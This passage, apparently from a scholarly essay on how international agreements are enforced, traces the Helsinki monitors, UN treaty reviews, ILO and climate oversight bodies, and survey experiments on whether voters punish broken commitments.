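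Most Soviet activists thought the non-binding Final Act was weaker than the binding UN human rights covenants. The physicist Yuri Orlov disagreed. The covenants had been nearly useless to the activists, because the UN had never checked whether Moscow was keeping them and hadn't answered the activists' letters. The Final Act had readers in the Soviet Union, and it made human rights part of an agreement on peace, which gave the other 34 governments a reason to care how Moscow treated its citizens. Those governments had also arranged to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to review progress.

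### The Moscow group and its numbered documents

On 12 May 1976, at a press conference called by the physicist Andrei Sakharov, Orlov announced the formation of a group later known as the Moscow Helsinki Group. In its declaration, which appeared in the underground bulletin *Chronicle of Current Events* (1976), the group said it would monitor Principle VII and the humanitarian section. The group's official title stated that its purpose was to "assist" or "promote" the agreement. According to the Helsinki Commission's *A Thematic Survey of the Documents of the Moscow Helsinki Group* (1981), the founders chose this wording to stress their loyalty and willingness to cooperate with the authorities.

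The Moscow Helsinki Group's eleven founders collected complaints from citizens, compiled them into numbered documents on particular kinds of violation, and addressed these to the signatory governments. The authorities intercepted letters to the embassies, so foreign journalists carried the documents instead, as The Moscow Times' *On This Day in 1976 the Moscow Helsinki Group Was Founded* (2020) recounts. Foreign radio stations then broadcast the contents into the Soviet Union, where listeners learned of the group and sent it more complaints.

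Document 5, one of the first, described how officials took children away from Baptist and Adventist parents who gave them religious instruction. Others covered emigration, unfair trials and the treatment of political prisoners. People also came in person, including Ivan Kareysha, who travelled from a village in the Vitebsk region after his collective farm expelled him for complaining about local officials. By September 1982 the group had issued 195 documents, which the Chronicle of Current Events' *Moscow Helsinki Group, 1976-1982* (2021) lists by date.

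### Groups in other republics and countries

A Ukrainian group formed in November 1976 and a Lithuanian one in December, followed by groups in Georgia and Armenia in early 1977. Their members came mainly from existing national movements. The Final Act gave a common set of demands to Ukrainians who wanted to protect their language and Baptists who wanted to teach their children, and Alexeyeva considers this alliance the movement's great unexpected result. In 1968, 70 percent of the signatories to a wave of protest petitions were Muscovites. In 1977 and 1978, 73 percent of those who signed protests against the Moscow group's arrests came from outside the capital, although signing was much more dangerous for them than for Muscovites.

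In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77 appeared on 1 January 1977 and called on the government to respect rights it had already accepted. It was only partly a product of Helsinki, because its founding text relied heavily on the UN covenants. These had taken effect in Czechoslovakia in 1976, and the government had just published them in its register of laws.

The link to the Final Act is even weaker in Poland. Intellectuals set up the Committee for the Defense of Workers in September 1976 to help workers whom the authorities had punished for protesting against food prices. The committee drew on Poland's constitution and international agreements, but it would probably have formed without the Final Act.

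### Washington and the review meetings

After the signing, the American congresswoman Millicent Fenwick met Orlov and two other activists in Moscow. She then proposed a body to monitor the agreement, and in June 1976 Congress created the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually called the Helsinki Commission. Its members came from both houses of Congress and three government departments. Its staff translated and published the Soviet groups' documents. A private American group, Helsinki Watch, followed in 1978 and grew into Human Rights Watch. *Would You Believe* (Osnos 2021) covers that history. The boomerang pattern is unusually easy to trace here because the activists helped create the foreign institution that took up their complaints.

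The Moscow group prepared 26 documents for the Belgrade meeting, which opened in October 1977. The Americans accused the Soviet Union of violating the humanitarian articles, but the Western Europeans could not agree to support them. Alexeyeva still considered Belgrade a victory, because governments had never before accused the Soviet Union of human rights violations at such a meeting, let alone cited complaints from Soviet citizens. For the Madrid meeting, which opened in November 1980 and lasted almost three years, the group prepared 138 documents.

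At Madrid, the Soviet delegation reluctantly agreed to a separate meeting on contacts between people in exchange for the disarmament conference Moscow wanted. The meeting took place in Bern in 1986. The Helsinki Commission's *Annual Report of the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1987) lists the results: Romania settled about half of the cases on the American list, Bulgaria settled 12 of 18, and the Soviet authorities agreed to let 65 families leave, about 200 people. These concessions were small, but they are among the clearest that anyone can tie to a review meeting.

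The Vienna meeting ran from November 1986 to January 1989. Its concluding document committed governments to respect people's right to monitor the Helsinki provisions and to form groups for that purpose. By then the Soviet Union had spent a decade imprisoning people for doing this.

### What the monitors suffered

Three days after the announcement, officials warned Orlov that the group would face the full force of the law, but they did not begin the arrests until February 1977. Alexeyeva thinks they hesitated because persecuting the group would so plainly violate an agreement they valued. The KGB, the security police, took the group seriously. It told the Politburo that the group's documents were undermining Soviet claims to be implementing the Final Act, according to reports in the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016).

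Between February 1977 and June 1978 the police arrested twenty monitors and members of an allied group that investigated the abuse of psychiatry, according to the Helsinki Commission. Orlov got seven years in a labour camp and five of internal exile. By September 1982, 38 members of the five Soviet groups were imprisoned, serving a total of 355 years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dissent in the USSR*. The Ukrainian group fared worst, with 39 of its 41 members losing their liberty and four dying in the camps, according to a former member cited by the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group (KHPG).

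The Moscow group dissolved itself in September 1982, when only three members were still free. One of them, the lawyer Sophia Kalistratova, faced criminal charges. The group's last statement, Bonner, Meiman and Kalistratova's *MHG 195, Sept ’82*, reported that the main evidence against her was the group's own documents. In 1985 the CIA judged that the authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity.

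Alexeyeva admitted in 1984 that the groups had failed in their main aim of getting Western governments to moderate Soviet repression. The Soviet government had to choose between prestige abroad and control at home, and it gave up some prestige. But the psychiatry group did secure the release of several people whom the authorities had confined to hospitals for political reasons, with help from foreign psychiatrists who had examined earlier victims.

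### Did Helsinki help to end communist rule?

The Final Act put human rights on the agenda of East–West relations and gave scattered opposition groups a common platform. Daniel Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that its human rights norms undermined one-party rule and contributed significantly to the largely peaceful changes of 1989, though other causes mattered too.

The historian Sarah Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011) emphasizes people more than norms. It follows a transnational network of activists that made human rights a central subject of East–West diplomacy and influenced governments on both sides. This account better explains why the Final Act continued to have an effect, since the diplomats at Belgrade could easily have ignored it if nobody had sent them evidence.

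One rival explanation is economic failure. Several Eastern European governments had borrowed heavily from Western banks, and the price of oil, a major Soviet export, fell by roughly half in 1986. Bencsik (2025) argues that governments could suppress the post-Helsinki opposition fairly easily unless they were in debt and needed new loans. Debt can't be the full explanation, though, because Romania had repaid nearly all its foreign debt by 1989 and its government still fell that December.

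Mikhail Gorbachev's choices fit the timing better. The British government told Parliament that compliance had not improved significantly in the first half of 1986 (Hansard, 1986). It later reported that Moscow had released most of the best-known Jewish prisoners of conscience and was letting more Jews emigrate (Hansard, 1987). The Final Act had been in place throughout, but Gorbachev had come to power in 1985. Similarly, Poland's government crushed the trade union Solidarity with Soviet encouragement in December 1981, but Gorbachev let Solidarity take office in 1989. In *The Helsinki process and the disintegration of the Soviet Union*, Fon Zaal' (2014) counts Helsinki as one of several causes and thinks that before Gorbachev it mattered only to dissidents, whom the state repressed.

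Thomas's side can answer that Helsinki may have influenced Gorbachev. Chernyaev, who had followed the Basket Three debate from inside the party, became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser. Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West, and Soviet diplomats had learned from a decade of review meetings that human rights would come up. This argument is reasonable, but a reformer who needed Western trade and fewer missiles might have freed the prisoners without the Final Act.

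Nationalism is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because in Ukraine and Lithuania the same people were often both nationalists and Helsinki monitors. The Final Act gave them safer language for much older grievances, at least until the arrests. Albania also complicates any strong version of the Helsinki argument, because one-party rule had already ended there when it signed the Final Act in September 1991. However, one-party rule ended a little later in Albania than elsewhere, and the country had its neighbours' example to follow.

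| Link in the argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens used the published text | The groups' declarations and numbered documents | Documented |
| Their reports reached foreign governments | American translations, speeches at Belgrade | Documented |
| Review meetings won concessions | Emigration cases settled around the Bern meeting | Documented, but on a small scale |
| Monitoring reduced repression before 1986 | Mass arrests, the Moscow group's dissolution | Mostly contradicted |
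| Helsinki shaped Gorbachev's reforms | Chernyaev's career, Soviet interest in Western goodwill | Inferred |
| The opposition networks helped to end communist rule | Charter 77's Václav Havel became president in December 1989 | Continuity of people documented, causal weight inferred |

### What made a non-binding text usable

The Final Act had to be published before citizens could hold officials to it. The covenants had more legal force, but a farm worker who had never seen them could not accuse an official of breaking them. Once the newspapers had printed the Final Act, officials could hardly call it foreign propaganda. In 1990 a Russian court annulled Orlov's conviction, partly because his writings had criticised failures to comply with international agreements on human rights. The same argument was available to the judges in 1978, but they were not free to accept it.

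Specific wording made individual grievances easier to pursue. Western diplomats could give a Soviet delegation a list of divided families and ask for an answer on each name, which is much harder to do with a general promise to respect freedom. The wording also had to be tight enough to be useful. At Bern, the United States alone rejected the final compromise text because it judged that the loopholes outweighed the benefits.

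Scheduled review meetings gave the monitors a deadline and governments a recurring reason to read the monitors' documents. The Final Act set only the first meeting, in Belgrade, and left the diplomats there to arrange the next. This was enough to keep the process going after the police broke up the Moscow group, and Western delegations could keep using the group's documents while the people who wrote them were in prison.

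## International reports as information for NGOs, the press and parliaments

The Helsinki monitors depended on review meetings that diplomats had to negotiate one at a time, while the main UN human rights treaties have a permanent schedule of reviews. Every few years, each member government must report on its own conduct to a committee of independent experts, and its critics can send the committee their own accounts.

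### The reporting cycle

1. **State report.** The government describes its laws and practices. Under the torture convention, the first report is due within a year of joining and later ones every four years.
2. **Shadow reports.** NGOs send the committee reports that check or contradict the government's own.
3. **Public questioning.** Officials travel to Geneva and answer the committee's questions, usually in two or three sessions of three hours each.
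4. **Concluding observations.** The committee publishes its criticisms and recommends specific reforms. Most lawyers think these recommendations are not legally binding.
5. **Next report.** The government has to explain what it has done since, and committee members point out the recommendations it ignored.

The reporting system developed slowly, as Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons recount in *The Proof is in the Process* (2020). Niger submitted the first report in January 1970, under the convention on racial discrimination. Throughout the 1980s, members from the Soviet bloc prevented the committees from judging individual states, so concluding observations became standard only after the Cold War.

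When Ecuador reported on torture in 2009, for example, a local foundation for victims of violence sent the committee a shadow report. Its description of ill-treatment in detention conflicted with the government's account, and the committee raised the inconsistencies in its concluding observations.

### Inspectors and alarms

Political scientists distinguish two ways of finding violations, using terms that Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz coined in 1984 to describe oversight by the US Congress. In a "police patrol", the institution looks for violations itself, while in a "fire alarm" system it waits for the people affected to complain.

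Dai's voting model depends on how well each group can see what the government does. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002), Dai argued that treaties collect information differently depending on whether the victims of a breach can easily detect it and whether their own government shares their interest in exposing it. The table applies this reasoning to three fields.

| | Who notices a breach? | Will their own government pursue it? | Usual source of information |
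|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Exporters who lose sales | Usually | Firms complain to their government |
| Chemical weapons | Hardly anyone | Yes, if it finds out | International inspectors |
| Torture | Prisoners and their families | No, it is the offender | NGOs report to a committee |

The human rights committees seldom carry out inspections and rely on others to alert them to possible violations. Shadow reports let victims do this without their government's help.

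### Do repeated reviews reduce abuse?

In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) studied 154 members of the torture convention from 1988 to 2014. They measured abuse with Fariss's scores, which correct for monitors' rising standards but cover killings and disappearances as well as torture.

Countries that report may differ from those that don't, so Creamer and Simmons first estimated each country's chance of being reviewed in a given year, using factors including its income, institutions, past abuses and earlier reviews. They then gave more weight to cases where the actual outcome had been unlikely. In a simplified version, a reviewed country that had an 80 percent chance of review counts 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times, and one with a 20 percent chance counts 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times. Without this weighting, they would mostly be comparing the keenest reporters with the most reluctant.

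A country's score was on average 0.235 higher, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, two years after each additional review. The difference made by a single review alone was barely distinguishable from zero. Creamer and Simmons think reviews work cumulatively, because recommendations get more specific each time and a government finds it harder to go back on its earlier public statements.

They call the gain of 0.235 modest, but Ukraine's score rose by only 0.185 in the year after the Orange Revolution of 2004. The gain seems surprisingly large for a process that involves some paperwork and a few hours of questioning. Unmeasured differences between countries might explain part of it. In their sensitivity test, the result was no longer significant at the 5 percent level once they assumed that reviewed countries had an unmeasured advantage of 0.1 on the same scale.

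*The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women’s Rights* (2018), an earlier study by Creamer and Simmons, similarly linked repeated reviews under the women's convention to less discrimination.

### Four ways reviews might work

For *The Proof is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons read the state reports under four treaties: the civil and political rights covenant and the conventions on torture, women and children. They scored each report on three things:

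- quality, meaning whether the government admitted shortcomings and set out specific steps to address them
- responsiveness, meaning how well it answered the committee's previous recommendations
- data, meaning whether it included meaningful statistics on outcomes

Scores for report quality generally rose over the decades, although they have been less consistent in recent years under the covenant and the children's convention. In 1990, fewer than 10 percent of reports under the covenant contained statistics. The scores don't measure whether a government's figures were accurate.

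Creamer and Simmons suggest four mechanisms by which reviews could improve practice. They look for signs of each but don't test whether any of them caused the improvement.

**Elite socialisation** means that officials come to accept the committee's standards through repeated contact. The main evidence is that reports have become franker and more responsive. This evidence is fairly weak, because officials can learn to write better reports without changing their views on prisons.

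**Learning** means picking up methods that have worked elsewhere. One committee member suggested that Chile prosecute human traffickers under money-laundering laws, as Argentina had begun to do. Latin American delegations often include police chiefs and officials from the ministries that would have to carry out such advice. But officials in three wealthy democracies were generally unwilling to learn much from the process, according to interviews cited by Creamer and Simmons.

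**Domestic mobilisation** is the mechanism closest to the idea of a compliance constituency. Between 2007 and 2014, the UN Committee against Torture typically received more than five shadow reports for each state report, and in most years local groups submitted more of these shadow reports than international NGOs did.

Creamer and Simmons searched leading newspapers in fifteen Latin American countries and found that coverage of the torture reviews jumped in the year of the review and stayed higher the year after. But there were few articles; the Mexican newspaper *Reforma* published only eleven on the reviews or their recommendations in roughly two decades. This is enough coverage to inform campaigners and politicians, but probably not most voters.

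**Law development** happens when courts use the committees' work. In a case about Costa Rica's ban on in vitro fertilisation, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights cited 22 sets of concluding observations to help show that the right to life does not give an embryo absolute protection.

### Late reports, empty reports and captured NGOs

Many governments report late or not at all. By the end of 2017, 25 of the torture convention's 162 members had never submitted a first report, and Somalia's was 26 years overdue. Another 37 had a later report overdue. The convention's committee has begun to review some states without a report, so governments can no longer count on avoiding scrutiny by not reporting.

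Dictatorships were about as likely to report as democracies, but their reports were much less candid. Creamer and Simmons argue that even an evasive report is useful, because it gives local groups an official account to contradict. This seems right where such groups can speak freely, but elsewhere an evasive report may never be challenged.

Reverse causation is harder to rule out. A government that has already decided to reform its prisons has more good news to report and may be more willing to face the committee. The weighting adjusts for a country's past record but not for private intentions, such as those of a new justice minister.

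Governments can also capture NGOs, for example by funding friendly groups to write flattering shadow reports, or frighten independent groups into silence. Local groups sent an average of two or three reports where torture was fairly regular, but they were much more reluctant than international NGOs to report on governments that tortured systematically. The committee may therefore hear least from local people in the countries where abuse is worst. Some governments, however, complain that committees rely too heavily on unverified claims.

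### A second test from labour rights

*International Monitoring and Labor Rights* (Ma 2025) compares the two International Labour Organization (ILO) committees that monitor workers' rights to form unions and bargain collectively. Both committees belong to the ILO, so differences in budget or prestige between organisations can't explain the results.

The Committee of Experts consists of 20 jurists who review governments' answers to a questionnaire, normally every three years for the most important conventions. It covers only conventions the state has ratified. A government can choose which unions to consult, or consult none. Ma classes this as a police patrol, which is a loose use of the term because the jurists mostly review paperwork.

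The Committee on Freedom of Association relies on complaints to learn of alleged violations. Unions, employers' associations and international federations can complain about any member state, even one that has not ratified the relevant conventions. Where national unions are not independent of the government, the committee accepts complaints from local ones, which partly solves the problem of captured groups.

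Ma used records on 177 countries from 1985 to 2012 and an index of 37 kinds of violation. The index separates violations in law, such as a ban on unions, from violations in practice, such as arresting the organisers of a legal strike. Reports by the Committee of Experts were followed by better laws but no improvement in practice. Reports that began with a complaint were followed by improvements in both.

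This fits the idea that people who experience a breach supply information that governments leave out. But the index draws partly on the ILO's own reports, so a complaint could lower a country's score during the dispute and the score could recover afterwards, even if the committee achieved nothing. Countries where unions can file complaints also have organised workers, who might have won some of these disputes anyway.

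### How parliaments become enforcers

A treaty often gives parliament a role because the government needs new laws to carry it out. The torture convention, for instance, requires its members to make torture a crime. Parliamentary committees can then question ministers about delays, and an international recommendation gives them something specific to ask about.

Creamer and Simmons traced the use of international reports in legislative debates. In 2004, the UN Committee against Torture recommended that Argentina set up a national body to inspect prisons and investigate torture. Argentina still had not done so when a UN subcommittee visited in 2012. A senator then urged colleagues to act quickly because the subcommittee's representatives would return, and in November Congress passed a law to create the body.

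Chile's government introduced a bill in 2009 to bring the country's definition of torture into line with the UN Convention against Torture, citing the Committee against Torture's recommendations from that year. The bill died, but deputies tried again in 2014, and a law passed in 2016 after senators removed an article that would have exempted torture from amnesties and time limits on prosecution. Many of the legislators who cited the committee probably wanted reform already, so its recommendations may have helped them win the argument without changing their views.

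In *Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements* (2015), Yonatan Lupu argues that human rights treaties restrain governments more in countries with more legislative veto players, which are parties or chambers whose agreement the government needs in order to change policy. Suppose a president proposes a bill granting emergency powers to detain protesters without trial. If a coalition partner can block the bill, the treaty gives that partner another reason to do so and a way to explain the decision to voters.

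But a veto preserves existing law. It helps compliance when a government only has to leave people alone, and hinders it when new legislation is needed, as the Chilean senators showed. Climate commitments nearly always need new legislation.

### Britain's Climate Change Committee

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 reduces this difficulty by putting emissions limits into law years in advance. It set a long-term target, which since 2019 has been net zero emissions by 2050, and created an independent adviser, the Climate Change Committee (CCC).

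1. The CCC recommends a carbon budget, which caps the country's total emissions over five years.
2. Ministers propose a budget about twelve years before it begins. They must explain any departure from the CCC's advice, and both houses of Parliament must approve the budget.
3. The CCC reports to Parliament on progress every year.
4. Ministers must publish a reply.

Once the UK Parliament has approved a carbon budget, ministers can loosen it only if circumstances have changed significantly, and they must first consult the Climate Change Committee (CCC). Some ministers thought the budget for 2023 to 2027 was too costly, so the government adopted it in 2011 on condition that it be reviewed later. The CCC advised that nothing had happened to justify a change, and in 2014 the government kept the budget.

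The CCC also tracks Britain's international promises, including the pledge in its Paris Agreement NDC to cut emissions by 68 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. In July 2024 the CCC told Parliament that credible plans covered only about a third of the reductions still needed. An opposition MP or a small charity could quote this figure without modelling the energy system.

In *The Influence of Climate Change Advisory Bodies on Political Debates* (2021), Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan studied parliamentary debates and found that politicians of all the main parties treated the CCC as a trusted source and often cited it in support of more ambitious policy.

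The Paris Agreement can't explain all of this, because Britain's Climate Change Act is seven years older. Britain met its first three carbon budgets, but the 2008 financial crisis made the early ones easier to meet. The Climate Change Committee can't force ministers to act, and a later Parliament could abolish it. In October 2025 the Conservatives, who had legislated for net zero in 2019, promised to repeal the Act if they returned to power.

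### The Paris transparency reports

The Paris Agreement requires each party to publish a biennial transparency report containing an inventory of its emissions and an account of its progress towards its NDC. The first reports were due by 31 December 2024, although the poorest countries and small island states could file later. Roughly half of the nearly 200 parties missed the deadline. China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States filed, while India submitted a report under the older system. The second reports are due at the end of December 2026, but not from the United States, which left the agreement that January.

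Technical experts review each report under the Paris Agreement, and other governments can then ask questions about it. NGOs may observe the questioning but have no formal right to submit shadow reports, and the agreement requires the process to be non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty. Ma notes that the reports rely primarily on governments' own accounts, as the G7 and OECD's voluntary reporting framework relies on AI companies' accounts. If the ILO results also hold for the Paris Agreement, its reports should improve climate laws and plans more than they reduce emissions.

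Clear examples of NGOs or legislators using the first reports against their own governments are hard to find. The reports are long, technical and still new. In Britain, campaigners already get a more critical assessment from the Climate Change Committee every year. The reports could be more useful in countries that have rarely published an emissions inventory, where a journalist may now have a recent official figure to compare with the government's target.

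## Whether voters punish broken commitments

A newspaper may report that a government has missed its climate target, but the government has little to fear if readers don't mind. The claim that voters enforce international commitments rests on four premises:

1. Voters learn that the government has broken a commitment.
2. They mind the breach itself, and not only the policy.
3. They mind enough to change their vote.
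4. Politicians expect this and act accordingly.

Researchers have much better evidence for the second premise than for the others, and nearly all of it comes from survey experiments.

### How a survey experiment isolates the commitment

A survey experiment avoids the selection problem, which arises here because governments tend to sign agreements that their voters already like. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups and describes the same policy to both, but tells only one group that the policy breaks an agreement. The groups are alike on average, so a sizeable gap in their answers must come from that information. If 60 percent of the group not told about the agreement approve of the policy, and 52 percent of the other group do, learning of the breach lowered approval by 8 percentage points.

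The extra sentence also gives people another reason to dislike the policy, and any reason might lower approval a little. Some researchers therefore give a third group a placebo, an argument of similar length that doesn't mention an agreement.

### Sanctions, torture and solitary confinement

In an experiment published in 2008, Michael Tomz asked people about an embargo on imports from Burma. Chaudoin reports in *Promises or Policies?* (2012) that those who read that the embargo would violate international law were about 17 points more likely to oppose it. Burma had a repressive military government, so these respondents weren't simply treating "international law" as another name for human rights.

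Torture is a harder test because most people already have an opinion about it. Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, asked a representative sample of 2,817 Americans whether their country should torture captured combatants who might have useful information. Support for torture was about 6 points lower among those who read that the United States had signed treaties forbidding it under any circumstances, according to Chilton and Linos's review of such experiments, *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*. In a second survey of 6,101 Americans, a treaty that clearly banned torture moved opinion by 8 points, and the prospect of prosecution by an international court moved it by 5.

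Adam Chilton's 2014 experiment asked 1,859 Americans about long-term solitary confinement. Naming a treaty that prohibits it lowered support by 4 points, even compared with a placebo that called the practice a human rights violation without naming a treaty. In follow-up questions, people who had read about the treaty were no more likely than others to call solitary confinement immoral or to say that the country should honour its commitments, but they were more likely to think the practice fell short of international standards. They may have cared less about a broken promise than about how their country compared with others.

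Katerina Linos similarly found that a nonbinding UN recommendation raised American support for tax-funded health insurance and paid maternity leave by at least 10 points more than the same advice from American experts did.

One attempt to repeat Wallace's result largely failed. In 2016, Chilton and Mila Versteeg used a similar design with 2,159 Americans, but described the prisoners as people plotting against the government. Mentioning the treaties lowered support for torture by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and mentioning the US Constitution made no clear difference either. Perhaps people in every group already knew that torture was illegal. If so, the experiment would understate how much the law matters to them. Wallace similarly found that reading about the treaties didn't change military veterans' views, although it did change civilians' views.

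### People who have already made up their minds

In Chaudoin's experiment, about 2,500 Americans read about a fictional company that made metal brackets and was losing sales to a cheaper European competitor. In the story, the president restricted imports to save jobs. Approval was 68.8 percent among those who read no argument against the restriction, and 58.0 percent among those who read that it violated free trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. A vague placebo about "adverse consequences" lowered approval only to 64.5 percent, and a warning about job losses at construction companies only to 67.5 percent.

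Chaudoin then separated respondents by their general view of trade.

| View of free trade | Approval, no counterargument | Approval, told of the agreements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 points |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 points |
| Against | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 points |

The agreements seem to have mattered mainly to people without a firm view. Almost nine in ten opponents of free trade approved of the restriction even after reading that it was illegal. Respondents' views on trade explained about eleven times as much of the variation in approval as the argument they had read.

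The contrast between the groups is less certain than it looks in the table. Even the 14-point drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference of about 9 points between the undecided and the free traders could easily be chance, because the reported p-values imply a standard error of roughly the same size. But a follow-up experiment supports Chaudoin's reading. Among respondents who first answered questions that encouraged them to think about jobs lost to trade, mentioning the agreements lowered approval by only 2.4 points, compared with about 10 points among everyone else.

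If Chaudoin is right, a commitment does little to change the minds of the compliance constituency, because groups such as importers already oppose tariffs without a treaty. It may instead persuade people with no opinion on trade, which fits Simmons's idea of a pro-rights coalition growing into a larger pro-compliance one. But these people are also unlikely to choose a candidate based on trade.

Another follow-up, with about 500 people, tested why breaches bother them. Approval fell by 10 to 12 points when people read any one of three things: that the country would be going back on its word, that Europe would retaliate, or that a court would find the policy illegal. The effect of going back on its word just missed statistical significance. Foreign retaliation is unlikely over a human rights treaty or a climate pledge, so campaigners would have to rely on the other two reasons.

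### Climate pledges and foreign criticism

A pledge can change which policies people prefer even when there is no penalty for breaking it. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, surveyed 2,230 American adults in late 2018. Some read that a future government had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent, while others read that it had refused to join. All respondents then chose between pairs of policies. A 25 percent cut would cost the average household $32 a month, and a 10 percent cut would cost $10.

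| Choice | Without the pledge | With the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent cut over no action | 64% | 78% |
| 25 percent cut over 10 percent cut | 36% | 65% |
| 10 percent cut over no action | 74% | 75% |

The pledge increased support only for the policy that would fulfil it. Among Republicans, the share preferring a 25 percent cut to no action rose from 46 to 66 percent. Telling some respondents that the agreement had no penalties made no difference to their answers.

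A low pledge could reduce support for a deeper cut. When the government had pledged a 10 percent cut, 28 percent of respondents preferred the 25 percent cut to the 10 percent cut, fewer than when it had made no pledge. When it had pledged 30 percent, which neither policy would meet, 57 percent preferred the 25 percent cut.

These figures probably overstate the effect of a real pledge. The comparison group read that the government had refused to make a pledge, which may have discouraged support for action. People in the pledge group also read which options would honour the pledge and which would violate it, whereas ministers rarely describe their own policies as violations.

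In a second set of experiments, reported in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked how foreign criticism changes voters' reactions to a missed target. In the first of these, 2,884 Americans read that the United States had pledged a 25 percent cut and then done nothing, cut 5 percent or cut the full 25 percent. Half also read that many countries said the United States "should be ashamed of itself".

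| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut 25 percent | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a government that kept only a fifth of its promise was just 9 points less popular than one that kept all of it. If foreign governments criticised a government only when it fell short, the gap would be about 30 points. This suggests that voters mind a broken promise much more when somebody stops the government from claiming credit for trying.

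The government can limit the damage by apologising. When it admitted that the critics were right and promised to do more, the loss of approval for the 5 percent cut shrank from 22 points to 8. Telling other countries not to meddle barely changed opinion. *Strategies of Contestation*, which covers torture, trade and chemical weapons, also finds that governments can soften the backlash to an alleged breach, but that their supporters' foreign policy views limit how they can respond.

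Unlike Gruffydd-Jones's Chinese respondents, the American respondents did not rally behind their government. Criticism of the 5 percent cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and by 15 points even among Republicans. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries, so the results do not support, at least for voters, Terman's argument that governments listen more to their friends.

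### When a leader contradicts the law, and when the law backfires

Governments accused of a breach usually defend themselves, so Strezhnev, Simmons and Kim (2019), in *Rulers or Rules?*, tested whether a national leader's endorsement weakens the effect of legal arguments. They asked people in the United States, Australia and India about a refugee restriction that their government supported but that probably broke international law. Telling respondents about the law lowered support for the restriction by at most 10 points, and adding the leader's endorsement did not significantly weaken this effect. But the endorsement made Republicans more likely to believe that the restriction was legal, so a leader may avoid punishment by persuading supporters that there has been no breach.

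Cope and Crabtree (2020), in *A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law*, surveyed 1,335 citizens in Turkey face to face in September 2017. According to the registered design (Cope 2017, *International Law and Attitudes Toward Refugees*), interviewers described a hypothetical policy of refusing entry to any new Syrian refugees. Hearing about international law moved opinion about 6 points away from what the law requires. The backlash was strongest among less educated supporters of the ruling party.

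The next table gives results from several countries, as Chilton and Linos report them. The last three rows come from an experiment by Yonatan Lupu and Geoffrey Wallace, who asked about a government that violated human rights treaties while repressing an opposition group.

| Country | Issue | Shift towards the international rule |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refugees | +9 points |
| India | Refugees | +5 points |
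| Australia | Refugees | +3 points, not significant |
| Turkey | Refugees | −6 points |
| India | Repression | +8 points |
| Argentina | Repression | 0 |
| Israel | Repression | −4 points |

Chilton and Linos point out that the backlash occurred where international law was already a heated political issue and popular nationalist leaders opposed it. Turkey also hosted more refugees than any other country. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on very few countries. Only in the United States have researchers run repeated experiments on a wide range of topics. If the Turkish result is typical of such countries, a government there could gain support among voters by openly defying a treaty.

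### An experiment with sitting legislators

Voters' opinions matter for compliance only if politicians respond to them. One pair of experiments tested whether a commitment affects public opinion and whether public opinion then affects elected officials. The commitment was to a set of non-binding UN norms on how states should deal with human rights abuses by multinational companies.

Participants read a hypothetical story in which an American company pressured business owners to give up assets below market value. They then said whether the US government should freeze the company's assets, even though this would cost jobs. The first experiment recruited ordinary Americans online. Some read that the country had made a strong commitment to the norms, some read that it had made a weak one, and others read nothing about international law. Reading about the strong commitment increased support for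 freezing the assets.

For the second experiment, the researcher selected 102 members of the Massachusetts and Georgia legislatures at random, and persuaded 73 to take part by visiting their offices repeatedly instead of phoning or emailing. The interviews lasted from about twenty minutes to over an hour. Some legislators heard nothing about a commitment, some heard that the country had made a strong one, and some heard about the strong commitment and were also told that the public wanted the government to comply.

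Legislators who heard about the commitment were more willing to freeze the assets, and those who also heard about public support were more willing still. Public demand seems to have worked by making them think about reputation. The sample covered both sides of politics, since most of the Massachusetts legislators were liberals and most of those from Georgia were conservatives.

These results only weakly support the fourth premise. Splitting 73 people into three groups leaves about 24 in each, too few for precise estimates. No legislator heard that the public opposed compliance, so the experiment can't show whether opposition would have pushed them the other way. State legislators also have little say in foreign policy. In 2000, for example, the US Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state business with companies active in Burma.

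The legislators took no political risk, because the researcher promised not to quote them and the story didn't place the lost jobs in their districts. The interviewer told them about the commitment and the public's opinion. The strong commitment was fictional, and most of the legislators seemed not to know what the United States had actually agreed to, so probably few voters would know either.

Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use military force when they heard that the public favoured it. This suggests that politicians respond to public opinion on foreign policy, though not necessarily on treaties. In a study of German parliamentarians, those who believed most strongly in the legitimacy of international law were the most influenced by hearing that a policy would violate it, and they came from across the political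 spectrum. Some politicians may therefore keep commitments because they think they should, whatever their voters want.

UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* describes a survey in which 57 percent of climate policy experts expected criticism to substantially affect their own country's climate performance.

### From opinions to votes

The experiments can't test whether voters learn of a breach, because the researcher tells them about it. Even then, people don't always remember the information. In Chaudoin's survey, only two thirds of those who read about the trade agreements could identify that argument at the end, after about ten minutes. In their main analysis of shaming, Tingley and Tomz excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of the comprehension questions wrong. They acknowledge that they measured how people would react to hearing the criticism,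 and that many people might never hear it.

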